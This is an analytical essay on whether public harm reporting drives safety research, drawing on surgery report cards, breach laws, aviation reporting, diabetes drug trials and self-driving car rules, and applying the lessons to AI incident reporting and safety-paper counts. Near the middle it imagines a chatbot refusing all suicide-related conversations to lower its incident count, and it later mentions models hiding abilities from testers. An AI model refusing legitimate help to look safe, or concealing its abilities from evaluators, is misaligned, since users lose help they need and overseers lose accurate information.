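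Surgeons may avoid sick patients even if the records are complete. Dranove and colleagues point out that many scores rest on a small number of operations, so a little bad luck can put a good surgeon at the bottom of the list. Outcomes are less predictable for sick patients, so surgeons who fear bad publicity more than they value praise have a reason to avoid them. Weak surgeons also have a reason to prefer healthy patients, who usually do well whoever operates, because treating them makes it harder to tell a weak surgeon from a strong one.

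### The debate over the surgery result

Researchers mainly dispute how much of the earlier improvement came from better care. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that improvement when they looked only at bypass patients, which supports their view that selection explains it. Their main findings on health also held when they compared New York and Pennsylvania with only three nearby states, although the increase in hospital costs was no longer statistically significant. The evidence on deaths is weaker than that on heart failure, because deaths among sicker patients rose significantly in only some versions of the analysis.

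They also warn that their data cover at most the first four years of the report cards. That is probably too short for the mix of surgeons to change much, so they do not rule out large benefits later.

A blog post, Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), is more favourable to public report cards. It cites Dranove and colleagues and a 2012 study by Chen and Meinecke as evidence that report cards lead to both patient selection and better quality, and concludes that scores have neither effect unless the public can see them. The post overstates what Dranove and colleagues found, which was better matching of patients to hospitals. It also notes that patients choose surgeons at the same time as surgeons choose patients, which makes it hard to measure either choice alone.

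On either reading, publishing the scores changed what surgeons did. The disagreement matters for AI because the same pressure could lead one developer to fix a fault and another to stop serving the people the fault might harm.

### Data-breach laws and old server software

California passed the first US data-breach notification law in 2002. The law required a company to tell its Californian customers if it discovered that someone had accessed customers' personal data without permission. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes the usual theory of such laws, which is that companies improve their security because they fear losing customers after a breach.

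Security spending is hard to observe, but many web servers publicly show which version of their software they run, and the Internet Archive has saved this information for years. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, used it as a proxy for security spending to compare companies in California with companies elsewhere. He chose businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, because a national retailer would have had Californian customers wherever it was based.

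The law led Californian companies using Apache, then the most common server software, to run versions about ten days (0.33 months) newer. The average version was 19 months old, so this was a 1.7% improvement. Companies with more than 250 employees improved by 6.6% to 7.9%. Murciano-Goroff found no clear effect among users of Microsoft's server software, but those servers show only major versions, so he could not see smaller updates.

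Newer software is a real precaution, since companies with older versions were more likely to suffer a publicised hack. But companies can hide the version number, and about 10% of the observations lacked one. If all the hidden versions were the newest available, the improvement would be 2.7%, and if they were of average age, it would be 1.9%. Neither assumption covers companies hiding very old software, though Californian companies were no more likely than others to hide the version number.

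*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* is more favourable. It finds that breaches fell significantly after states adopted these laws, and that companies became more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. This result and the previous one could both be right, because a company can improve its security without updating its web server much sooner. But breach counts are hard to interpret. A notification law forces companies to disclose breaches they would have kept quiet, which raises the count, but it also gives them a reason not to look for breaches, which lowers it.

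A notification law can also direct effort towards one precaution. Some states exempted companies from notifying customers if the lost data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, which found that companies invested more in encryption in those states. Encryption protects customers after a thief gets the data but does not prevent the theft. An AI law that exempted developers with a certain safeguard from reporting would probably attract research to that safeguard, whether or not it was the best one.

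Companies did react strongly to news of a specific fault. In July 2002, before California's law, many companies updated Apache at once after the unexpected announcement of a security flaw in it. The shift was so large that Murciano-Goroff left the earlier period out of his analysis of the law. Companies learned from the announcement exactly what was wrong, and a new version fixed it. This fits the CT scanner case, where manufacturers already had promising remedies.

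Organisations can leave known security flaws unfixed even when the fix is free. In a preliminary draft of *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024) report that 57% of medium and large US organisations used server software with severe known flaws between 2000 and 2018, although secure versions were available. These organisations needed to install the results of research that others had already done, rather than wait for more research.

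### An audience that acts

Publishing safety records worked best where people saw the records and could put pressure on the company. Investors could sell shares in a mining company, and workers near a strong union could make demands, but a nursing home resident who receives a letter about a data breach can do much less.

In AI, published incident records could likewise influence business customers, who can switch models, insurers, who can raise premiums, and researchers, who can take a job at another laboratory. A company could ask for a model's incident record before signing a contract to use it. Share prices would put direct pressure only on publicly listed developers and publicly listed owners of developers.

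The mining case suggests that where a safety record appears matters as much as what it contains. The AI Incident Database is free and public, as the mine regulator's website was, but a business choosing a chatbot may never open it. Requiring developers to include their incident record in the documents they give customers might have more effect than improving the database.

### A measure that is hard to game

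A company can game a measure more easily if it decides what gets counted. Independent inspectors help, but they can also be lenient. Christensen and colleagues cite a study of restaurants in which hygiene inspectors became more likely to give scores just above the cutoff for a better grade once they knew that customers would see the grades.

AI developers often decide for themselves whether an event qualifies as an incident. They would have less influence over outcomes that other people record, such as deaths, hospital admissions and court judgments, or over tests that an outside organisation designs and runs. These records are also limited, because a hospital, for example, may not know that a patient had been talking to a chatbot.

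A chatbot can also do the equivalent of turning away patients. Suppose its developer makes it end every conversation that mentions suicide. It would almost never encourage self-harm in these conversations, but it would also almost never help anyone. A refusal is not always a failure, since directing someone to a crisis line may be the right response. To find out whether users were better off, researchers would have to follow everyone who raised the subject, as Dranove and colleagues followed everyone with a heart attack. At a minimum, developers would need to publish refusals alongside incidents.

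### Adjusting for use and risk

Comparing developers fairly requires dividing their incident counts by usage. It also requires a breakdown of what people use each model for, because some uses are much riskier than others. In the following invented example, the industry averages 5 incidents per million conversations about mental health and 0.1 per million other conversations.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
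|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 10 million | 1 million |
| Other conversations | 90 million | 99 million |
| Incidents recorded | 40 | 20 |
| Incidents predicted from industry averages | 59 | 14.9 |
| Recorded ÷ predicted | 0.68 | 1.34 |

Both developers have 100 million conversations, so A looks twice as dangerous as B by a simple incident rate. After adjusting for each developer's mix of uses, A has about a third fewer incidents than expected and B has about a third more. If customers saw only the simple rate, A could look safer by refusing to discuss mental health, and B would have little reason to study why its model was doing badly.

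Developers could game this adjustment because they hold the usage data. A developer that labelled more of its ordinary conversations as "mental health" would raise its predicted number of incidents and improve its score. An outside auditor would therefore need to check a random sample of the labels. The auditor should also look for differences in risk that the labels miss, such as how many users are children or already in crisis, since surgeons exploited the same kind of gap in the report cards.

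## Case histories: aviation, diabetes drugs and automated vehicles

The studies of mines, workplaces and surgeons measured how people used existing methods. The cases below trace how a record of harm can lead to new research, from the first reports to the people who paid for the research.

A case history can document who received a report, what they decided and when funding followed, but not what would have happened without the report. Case histories are also a biased sample, because agencies write at length about programmes they are proud of and not about hazards that were reported but never studied. The wind-shear research described below, for example, was nominated for the highest award in American aeronautics. These cases can therefore show how monitoring may affect research, but not how often it does.

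### How confidential reporting works in aviation

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to a NASA presentation (2021). The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

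The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. NASA took over the collection of reports in April 1976, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA does aeronautical research and cannot fine pilots, so people could describe their mistakes without reporting them to their regulator. The FAA reimburses NASA, but NASA pays the director's salary itself to protect the system's independence (NASA, 2016).

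NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If they see a hazard, they can send an alert, with no names in it, to an organisation able to fix the problem.
3. The analysts choose some reports for closer study and may phone the reporter for details.
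4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. It then removes other identifying details and destroys the original.
5. The anonymous account goes into a public database.

People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years. It also protects individuals, whereas the safe harbours proposed for AI would mostly protect companies.

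NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than 2 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts. Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. NASA cannot order such changes and depends on others to make them.

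According to a second NASA presentation (2021), the ASRS also supplied data to the human factors programme at NASA's Ames centre, which studies how people make mistakes with complex equipment. Researchers there used the reports to study fatigue, automation, how crews work together and how pilots handle several tasks at once. This shows that near-miss reports influenced the direction of research, but not whether NASA would have spent less on human factors without them.

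It is harder to tell how much manufacturers use the system. Between 2014 and 2023, ASRS staff ran 58 searches of the database for the FAA, 43 for airlines and only one for an aircraft manufacturer. But anyone can search the public database online, and users run more than 2,000 queries a month, so manufacturers may have searched it themselves.

### Wind shear: two crashes and a research programme

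Wind shear is a sudden change in the speed or direction of the wind. Its most dangerous form for airliners is the microburst, a column of cold air that drops out of a storm and spreads along the ground. An aircraft flying into one first meets a headwind, which lifts it, so the pilot may reduce power. It then meets sinking air and a tailwind, and loses speed and height while its engines are at reduced power. Arbuckle, Lewis and Hinton (1996), in *Airborne Systems Technology Application to the Windshear Threat*, count at least 26 US airline accidents since 1964 to which wind shear contributed. More than 500 people died in them.

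Research on wind shear had started well before the crashes that made it a political issue. An FAA research plan from the 1970s set out milestones and funding needs. According to *Case history of FAA/SRI wind shear models*, the FAA wanted computer models of the winds in real accidents so that engineers could test equipment and procedures against them. From 1976 the FAA also installed wind sensors around airports.

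In July 1982 a Pan American flight took off from New Orleans into a microburst and crashed, killing all 145 people on board and eight on the ground. The airport's sensors had not given adequate warning. According to NASA's *Concept to Reality*, the FAA then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the technology. In its report, the academy called for faster research on airborne sensors, especially ones that could detect wind shear ahead of the aircraft. Roland Bowles, a researcher at NASA's Langley centre, began planning a joint programme with colleagues at the FAA, but progress was slow at first.

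A second crash changed that in August 1985, when a Delta flight approaching Dallas–Fort Worth hit a microburst and 137 people died. The sensors on the ground detected the microburst two minutes after the crash. Congress came under pressure to act, and Congressman George Brown visited Langley, heard about its plans and then sought support for them. NASA and the FAA signed an agreement in July 1986.

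Bowles and his colleagues already knew what they wanted to study before the Dallas crash, so the crash probably increased the amount of research more than it changed its direction.

#### What the programme produced

The researchers first needed a way to say how dangerous a given wind was. Bowles devised a number called the F-factor, which measures how much climbing ability the wind takes away from an aircraft:

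remaining climbing ability = (thrust − drag) ÷ weight − F

For a typical twin-engine jet, the first term can reach about 0.17. In a wind shear with an F-factor of 0.10, the jet has 0.07 to spare. At 0.20 the remainder is −0.03, and the aircraft must lose speed or height whatever the pilot does. The F-factor also let engineers compare very different sensors on one scale.

Simulations then showed that early warning mattered far more than flying technique. When pilots tried three ways of escaping a microburst, the average height at which they recovered differed by only about 20 feet. Starting the escape five seconds earlier made a difference of almost 300 feet.

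NASA tested three kinds of forward-looking sensor. Radar measures the movement of raindrops, lidar uses a laser to measure the movement of dust, and the infrared sensor is meant to detect cold air. Nobody knew whether any of them would work from an aircraft. In the summers of 1991 and 1992, NASA deliberately flew a Boeing 737 into more than 75 microbursts and strong gusts. The radar's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with what the aircraft then measured. The lidar worked in Denver's dry air but gave no alerts in Orlando's heavy rain, and the infrared readings were not directly related to the danger.

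Crash investigations provided knowledge as well as pressure to improve safety. Engineers tested candidate sensors in computer models of past accidents to see whether the sensors would have given a warning. After a crash at Charlotte killed 37 people in July 1994, NASA reconstructed the microburst. The plane's detector had given no warning, but NASA estimated that NASA's radar would have warned the crew more than 30 seconds ahead.

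#### The rule that nearly came too early

In 1988 the FAA ordered airlines to install wind-shear detectors by the end of 1993. The order created a market, but it required only reactive detectors, which alert pilots once they are already in wind shear, and companies were already developing those. According to a NASA history of the test aircraft (2023), airlines would have had much less interest in a better detector if they had first fitted reactive ones to their whole fleets. Three airlines got exemptions giving them two more years to explore forward-looking systems.

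A rule that requires the best remedy already on the market can therefore weaken the case for research on a better one. A law that made AI developers install a particular filter after an incident could have the same effect, unless it let them delay installation while they tested something more ambitious.

The FAA certified the first forward-looking radar in September 1994. By June 1996 three manufacturers were selling such radars and had more than 2,000 orders. Public money paid for the riskiest part of the work. Jeremiah Creedon, the director of NASA's Langley center, later told the Senate that the problem had been "beyond the risk limit of commercial enterprises" (Creedon, in *Senate Testimony on Aeronautics by NASA Langley Center Director Creedon*). The manufacturers sent engineers to follow NASA's work and then developed their own products.

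Arbuckle and colleagues do not give the programme's cost. It lasted about seven years, and the first flight tests in Orlando alone involved more than 50 people. For comparison, *Concept to Reality* puts NASA's earlier research on cutting grooves in wet runways at about $1.4 million over eleven years, though that was a much simpler project.

According to NASA's history of the test aircraft, the wind-shear research might not have happened at all without the two crashes and the political pressure that followed, and manufacturers might have been slower to use the results without the FAA's rule. NASA was judging its own programme, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the crashes' role.

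#### Crashes and confidential reports

By 1985 the ASRS had been collecting reports for nine years, but Arbuckle and colleagues trace the programme to accidents and do not mention the ASRS. Pilots may well have reported frightening encounters with wind shear, and those reports may have helped someone, but the funding decisions followed crashes.

This partly reflects a division of labour. NASA describes the ASRS as covering the precursors of accidents, while the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, deal with the accidents themselves. The NTSB can also press for changes for years. It issued a series of wind-shear recommendations on training, warnings and cockpit instruments and, according to its records, closed all but 16 after the FAA had addressed nearly everything it asked for.

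Researchers learn from anonymous reports, but the reports put little pressure on anyone to provide new funding. If AI developers began sharing near misses through a system like aviation's ASRS, the most likely early effect would be a change in what existing researchers study.

### Diabetes drugs: from one alarm to a rule for all

Until 2008 a company could win approval for a new diabetes drug mainly by showing that it lowered blood sugar. Trials typically lasted six to twelve months or less, according to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2020). The FDA generally wanted only 300 to 600 patients treated for six months and 100 treated for a year. Companies often left out people with heart disease, although it is one of the main dangers of diabetes.

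In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published an analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug sold as Avandia. They estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. As with the painkiller Vioxx, the suspected harm was already common among the patients, so doctors could not have recognised it from individual cases. The warning came from pooled trial results rather than incident reports.

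The FDA responded in December 2008 with guidance on heart risk. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) states that the guidance is not binding and that companies may use other approaches. It still had force in practice because companies needed the FDA's approval. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that the agency might reject Takeda's drug alogliptin for lack of data on heart risk, although Takeda had applied months before the guidance was final.

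According to an internal FDA memo, although one drug had caused the alarm, the agency applied the guidance to all new drugs for type 2 diabetes, whether or not their early trials had shown any sign of heart trouble.

#### Why the trials had to be so large

The guidance required a company to rule out an 80% increase in the risk of major heart events before approval. If its data could not yet rule out a 30% increase, the company usually had to keep testing after the drug was on sale.

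A standard approximation gives the number of heart events a trial needs in order to rule out a given increase:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln R)²

R is the risk ratio to rule out, such as 1.8 for an 80% increase. The formula assumes that half the patients take the new drug, that the drug has no effect on the heart, and that the company wants a 90% chance of success at the usual 95% confidence. The last column of the table also assumes that 2% of patients have a heart event each year.

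| Increase to rule out | Heart events needed | Patient-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 122 | about 6,100 |
| 30% | 611 | about 30,500 |

Ruling out a 30% increase in the risk of heart events would take around 10,000 patients for three years. The old standard required 600 patients, 100 of whom stayed on the drug for a full year, which gave about 350 patient-years. At the same rate of heart events, about seven of those patients would have had one, far too few to reveal even a large increase in risk.

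Robert Heine, the head of diabetes drug development at Eli Lilly, acknowledged soon after the guidance that it might double the cost of development programmes. His company would have to pay for the trials, and he was forecasting, so his statement is weak evidence of what they eventually cost. The trials were certainly far larger than the ones they replaced.

#### Unexpected benefits

McGuire, Marx and colleagues (2019) count fifteen heart-outcome trials completed by the end of 2018 for three new classes of diabetes drug. None found an increase in major heart events, and six of the drugs benefited the heart.

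Several trials also found heart and kidney benefits that were not among the main outcomes they were designed to test, according to the American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021). This was partly luck, but a trial with enough patients to rule out a moderate harm also has a good chance of detecting a moderate benefit. Safety research can therefore have value beyond preventing harm, but a company may not count on that when deciding how much research to do.

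The original alarm about rosiglitazone looks weaker in hindsight. The FDA restricted the drug's use in 2010, then removed the restrictions after a re-examination of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks. The warning may well have been wrong, but it led to valuable research. Companies could easily have spent heavily and learned only that their drugs were harmless.

In March 2020 the FDA issued draft guidance to replace its 2008 document, as Turner (2020) explains in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*. The Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* reports that companies would no longer have to rule out the fixed levels of heart risk, but would need longer final-stage trials with more varied patients. Mezher (2020), in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*, describes this as a broader approach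 that covers more than heart risk. Reassuring results had helped to reduce one kind of required research and shift attention to other risks.

#### What the diabetes case can prove

Diabetes drugs are the clearest of the three cases because a signal from a drug already on sale changed what other companies had to study before approval. Both the amount and direction of heart safety research changed, and a document shows why.

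It is less clear how much research the rule added overall. Some companies would probably have run large trials anyway, hoping to advertise a benefit. Others may have dropped diabetes drugs that no longer looked worth the cost, as device makers did after the release of hidden injury reports. A difference-in-differences study could compare diabetes with another chronic disease whose drugs faced no such rule, provided that scientific opportunities were growing at a similar rate in both.

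The two thresholds also let a company start selling its drug once it had excluded the larger risk and finish the more demanding test after approval. This was a deliberate compromise between testing and early release. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to rule out severe failures before launch and rarer or milder ones within a fixed time afterwards.

### Automated vehicles: plenty of reports, little sign of research

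Makers of self-driving cars have faced two kinds of reporting rule in the United States. Both produce public data about a technology that uses machine learning, so they ought to offer the closest comparison with other AI systems.

#### California's disengagement reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver on its roads to report every year how far the cars drove and how often the driver took over. A takeover counts as a disengagement if the technology failed or if safety required the driver to act at once. Academic researchers have used the reports to sort failures by cause, and journalists have used them to rank companies by miles between disengagements.

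Developers and researchers criticised the rankings because the takeover count depends on much besides safety. Companies have to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and they judge differently. They also test on different roads. In an invented example, the same car might need one takeover every 1,000 miles in a city and one every 10,000 miles on a motorway.

| | Half city, half motorway | Mostly motorway |
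|---|---|---|
| City miles | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Motorway miles | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Disengagements | 55 | 19 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,818 | 5,263 |

The second pattern of testing nearly triples the score with the same software. Engineers also learn less from it, because most of the difficult situations are in the city. A company that cared about the ranking would have a reason to do research that is less useful. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

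#### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021), the order was meant to increase transparency and make the technology safer. It covers self-driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

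A crash must be reported if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the outcome was serious enough. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag among the triggers. Hitting a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user also counts. These thresholds are much lower than those in the AI reporting laws of California and New York.

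NHTSA has since amended the order three times. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and eased some requirements. The agency's chief counsel said the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). So the regulator believed that reporting was taking effort away from development, though the chief counsel gave an opinion rather than a measurement.

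The order's future is unsettled. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported that NHTSA planned to turn the order, then due to expire in April 2026, into a permanent rule. In 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments by 25 June on continuing to collect the reports.

The public data have serious gaps because companies may ask to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to this. An engineer at another company would need those three fields to learn from the crash. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details. The 2025 amendment changed the data fields, so a researcher cannot simply join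 the earlier and later files.

The reports also leave out how far each company drove, so the driverless taxi company Waymo has combined its reported crashes with its own mileage to compare its cars with human drivers. NHTSA has used crash reports when investigating possible defects. Both uses matter for safety, but they concern cars already on the road.

#### After the Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

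California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision. Its early reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

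The reporting order gave the government a way to punish Cruise for concealing what happened, which should make other companies more careful about what they report. In the recall, Cruise repaired a product already in use. The largest change in research spending came when General Motors ended the robotaxi programme, but it attributed that decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. Nobody outside the company can say how much the collision contributed. The closure resembles the device companies' exit from a market after lawsuits, except that Cruise had no other products.

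Neither California's reports nor the federal ones record research budgets, staff or the tests that companies run before a car reaches the road, so they cannot show whether reporting changed any of these. A better study would compare developers' simulation work and closed-track testing before and after the federal order of June 2021. Ideally, it would also track firms working on similar software that the order did not cover, but most data on simulation and track testing are private.

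### Who received the reports, who paid and who had to act

The table separates confidential aviation reports from the wind-shear crashes, because they led to research by different routes.

| Case | Who received the data | Who paid for the research | What compelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential aviation reports | NASA | Mostly government | Nothing, though NASA's own researchers could use the reports |
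| Wind-shear crashes | NTSB, FAA and the public | NASA and the FAA at first, then manufacturers | Political pressure, then a rule requiring detectors |
| Diabetes drugs | FDA, doctors and the public | Mostly drug companies | FDA approval |
| Automated vehicles | California and NHTSA | Mostly developers | No research duty in the reporting rules |

In both aviation and medicine, the organisation that learned about the harm could carry out research or require it. NASA employed researchers, and the FDA could refuse to approve a drug. NHTSA can investigate a defect and seek a recall, which gives a company a reason to repair its cars. But US carmakers do not need the agency's approval before they sell a new model, so it cannot demand a trial first, as the FDA can.

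Most AI reporting rules are more like the automated-vehicle case. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but it does not approve models and is not a research laboratory. A government could copy one part of the aviation system by sending the same reports to a public institute with its own AI researchers. It could also copy the FDA by making release conditional on new evidence, which would be a much larger step than collecting reports.

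Who should pay for safety research depends on who can profit from the results. Drug companies could afford outcome trials because each expected to sell a patented product. No manufacturer would risk funding research into whether an aircraft could detect a microburst, so the government paid until that was known. Research on whether a model hides its abilities from testers looks more like the microburst research, since the detection method may not work and every developer would benefit if it did.

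The delays were long in both of the cases that clearly produced research. The first certified radar came twelve years after the New Orleans crash, and the fifteen diabetes trials took until 2018, eleven years after the rosiglitazone analysis. AI developers may work faster because they don't have to wait for microbursts or heart attacks to occur before they can collect data. Even so, a study that covered only the first year after an incident could miss most of the effect on research. A developer that releases several models a year could also have replaced the model that failed long before the research was ready.

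## Counts of AI safety papers and funding

AI developers don't publish what they spend on each safety problem, but they do publish papers, and funders of outside research announce what they will fund and why. Several groups have counted the papers since 2025, so readers can compare their topics with the recorded harms.

### Papers from companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

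Many of these papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers split the credit using a method called fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. This prevents a company from getting full credit for a paper when only one of its thirty authors works there.

Over the period, the companies' safety research became more concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Their attention to ethics and bias declined, leaving that work mostly to the universities. Safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities', so the criticism is about the companies' choice of safety topics rather than neglect of safety as a whole.

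Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers for words linked to eight areas where they thought deployed AI posed high risks. They found 67 company papers (4% of the company total) and 217 academic papers (6% of the academic total).

| Area | Company papers | Academic papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 55% |
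| Medical | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Behavioural | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Commercial (advertising, hiring) | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

The behavioural papers covered topics such as persuasion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, although Character.ai, which makes companion chatbots, already faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

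Accuracy is the exception, as the companies published almost as many papers as the universities on hallucinations and coding errors, but less than half as many overall. Invented facts and broken code annoy paying customers every day, whether or not anyone files an incident report. This fits the earlier model of a developer, in which the developer first researches faults that already cost it money.

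### What the counts miss

The keyword search misses some relevant papers and counts some irrelevant ones. The medical keywords were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about chatbots and suicidal users would not count if its abstract used none of them. Only about a quarter of the medical papers that did count were safety research. A paper on using a language model to summarise company accounts could count under finance without studying any harm.

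The way papers were categorized also affects the finding about alignment. After a keyword filter, OpenAI's language models sorted each safety paper into exactly one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. They put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment, which the scheme defines as work before deployment. If a company noticed its chatbot flattering users and then studied how to train this out of the next model, that research would be a desirable response to monitoring, but these counts would make the company appear to be ignoring its deployed products.

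Paper counts also miss much of the relevant work. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. They could not count unpublished research, which may have increased. Published output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. The risk of lawsuits probably makes companies even less willing to publish research prompted by an incident.

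The totals are slightly uncertain too. One of the study's tables lists 1,527 papers for the companies after splitting authorship, and another lists 1,272. With the smaller total, and the matching one for universities, the shares would be 5% and 7%, and the conclusion would be much the same.

The timing of the data is a more serious limitation. Strauss and colleagues note that Anthropic had documented people using its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks, and they say that these risks had not led to proportionate research on safeguards. But Anthropic published that account in April 2025, a month after their data end. The large incidents of 2026 all came later still. The data also include no papers from Character.ai, so they cannot show how the company facing those lawsuits responded. The study shows that the topics of published research differed from a list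 of serious harms, but it does not compare research before and after any harm came to light.

### Newer counts

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share of ethics papers, which include work on discrimination and privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%.

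Recorded incidents also rose, but so did nearly everything else connected with AI after ChatGPT appeared. If recorded harms had driven the growth, a larger share of safety papers might have mentioned people whom AI had harmed. The share whose abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups rose only slightly, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. Only 0.8% of the safety papers, fewer than twenty, used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of the ethics papers.

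These figures are low partly because Silva and Oduro defined safety research as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and classed most work on social bias as ethics. They also read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed papers that were prompted by an incident but mention it only in the introduction. To check their labels, they used a second language model, which agreed with the first 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. The steady share is therefore fairly good evidence that this kind of research did not turn towards recorded harms as it grew, but weaker evidence about AI research as a whole.

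A count of safety papers alone could miss some effects of incident reports, because research on AI safety and AI ethics overlaps little. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) selected 6,442 papers from the two fields and found that only 9.5% used keywords from both. A report about a discriminatory hiring tool, for example, could influence ethics researchers without reaching safety researchers.

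### Should research follow past harm?

Strauss and colleagues give two reasons for the gap they found. The first is that companies have little commercial interest in publicising problems with products they sell, and only the companies hold the logs that outsiders would need to study those problems. The second is a concern with catastrophic risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger and which the researchers trace to earlier writing on human extinction. They think this concern has drawn attention away from harms that are already happening.

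People who worry about catastrophes would accept much of that description but reject the criticism. We can learn little from incident counts about disasters that have never occurred, so research on the most severe risks has to begin without those counts. Even for ordinary harms, frequency is a poor guide to how much research is needed. An existing filter might prevent three hundred incidents, while a danger that has caused none might need ten years of research. On this view, a laboratory should not divide its research budget in proportion to past incidents.

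I think severity does guide research in general, but it doesn't explain what the companies published. Strauss and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind evaluation in which persuasion scored highest of the risks tested, above cyber-security. A company guided by severity would presumably have studied persuasion heavily, yet the five companies together produced about six behavioural papers in five years. Silva and Oduro found a similar gap, with only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers mainly about controlling untrusted models, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

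The count of 28 leaves out a lot of relevant work. A method for reading a model's internal workings could help with deception even if the abstract never mentions it, and researchers on catastrophic risk often publish outside conferences. Of the safety papers, 72% concerned interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, and 94% relied on automated metrics. Researchers can do most of this work with a model and a benchmark, without access to users. Ease of study may explain the choice of topics at least as well as recorded harm or fear of catastrophe does. If so, better incident data could change research by making neglected problems easier to study, even if it put no extra pressure on anyone.

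### What funders say they are paying for

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a fund called the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and charities. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams applied. The funded projects include a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, a study by economists at Yale and MIT of the rules and incentives around AI systems, and an attempt to make the results of training more predictable.

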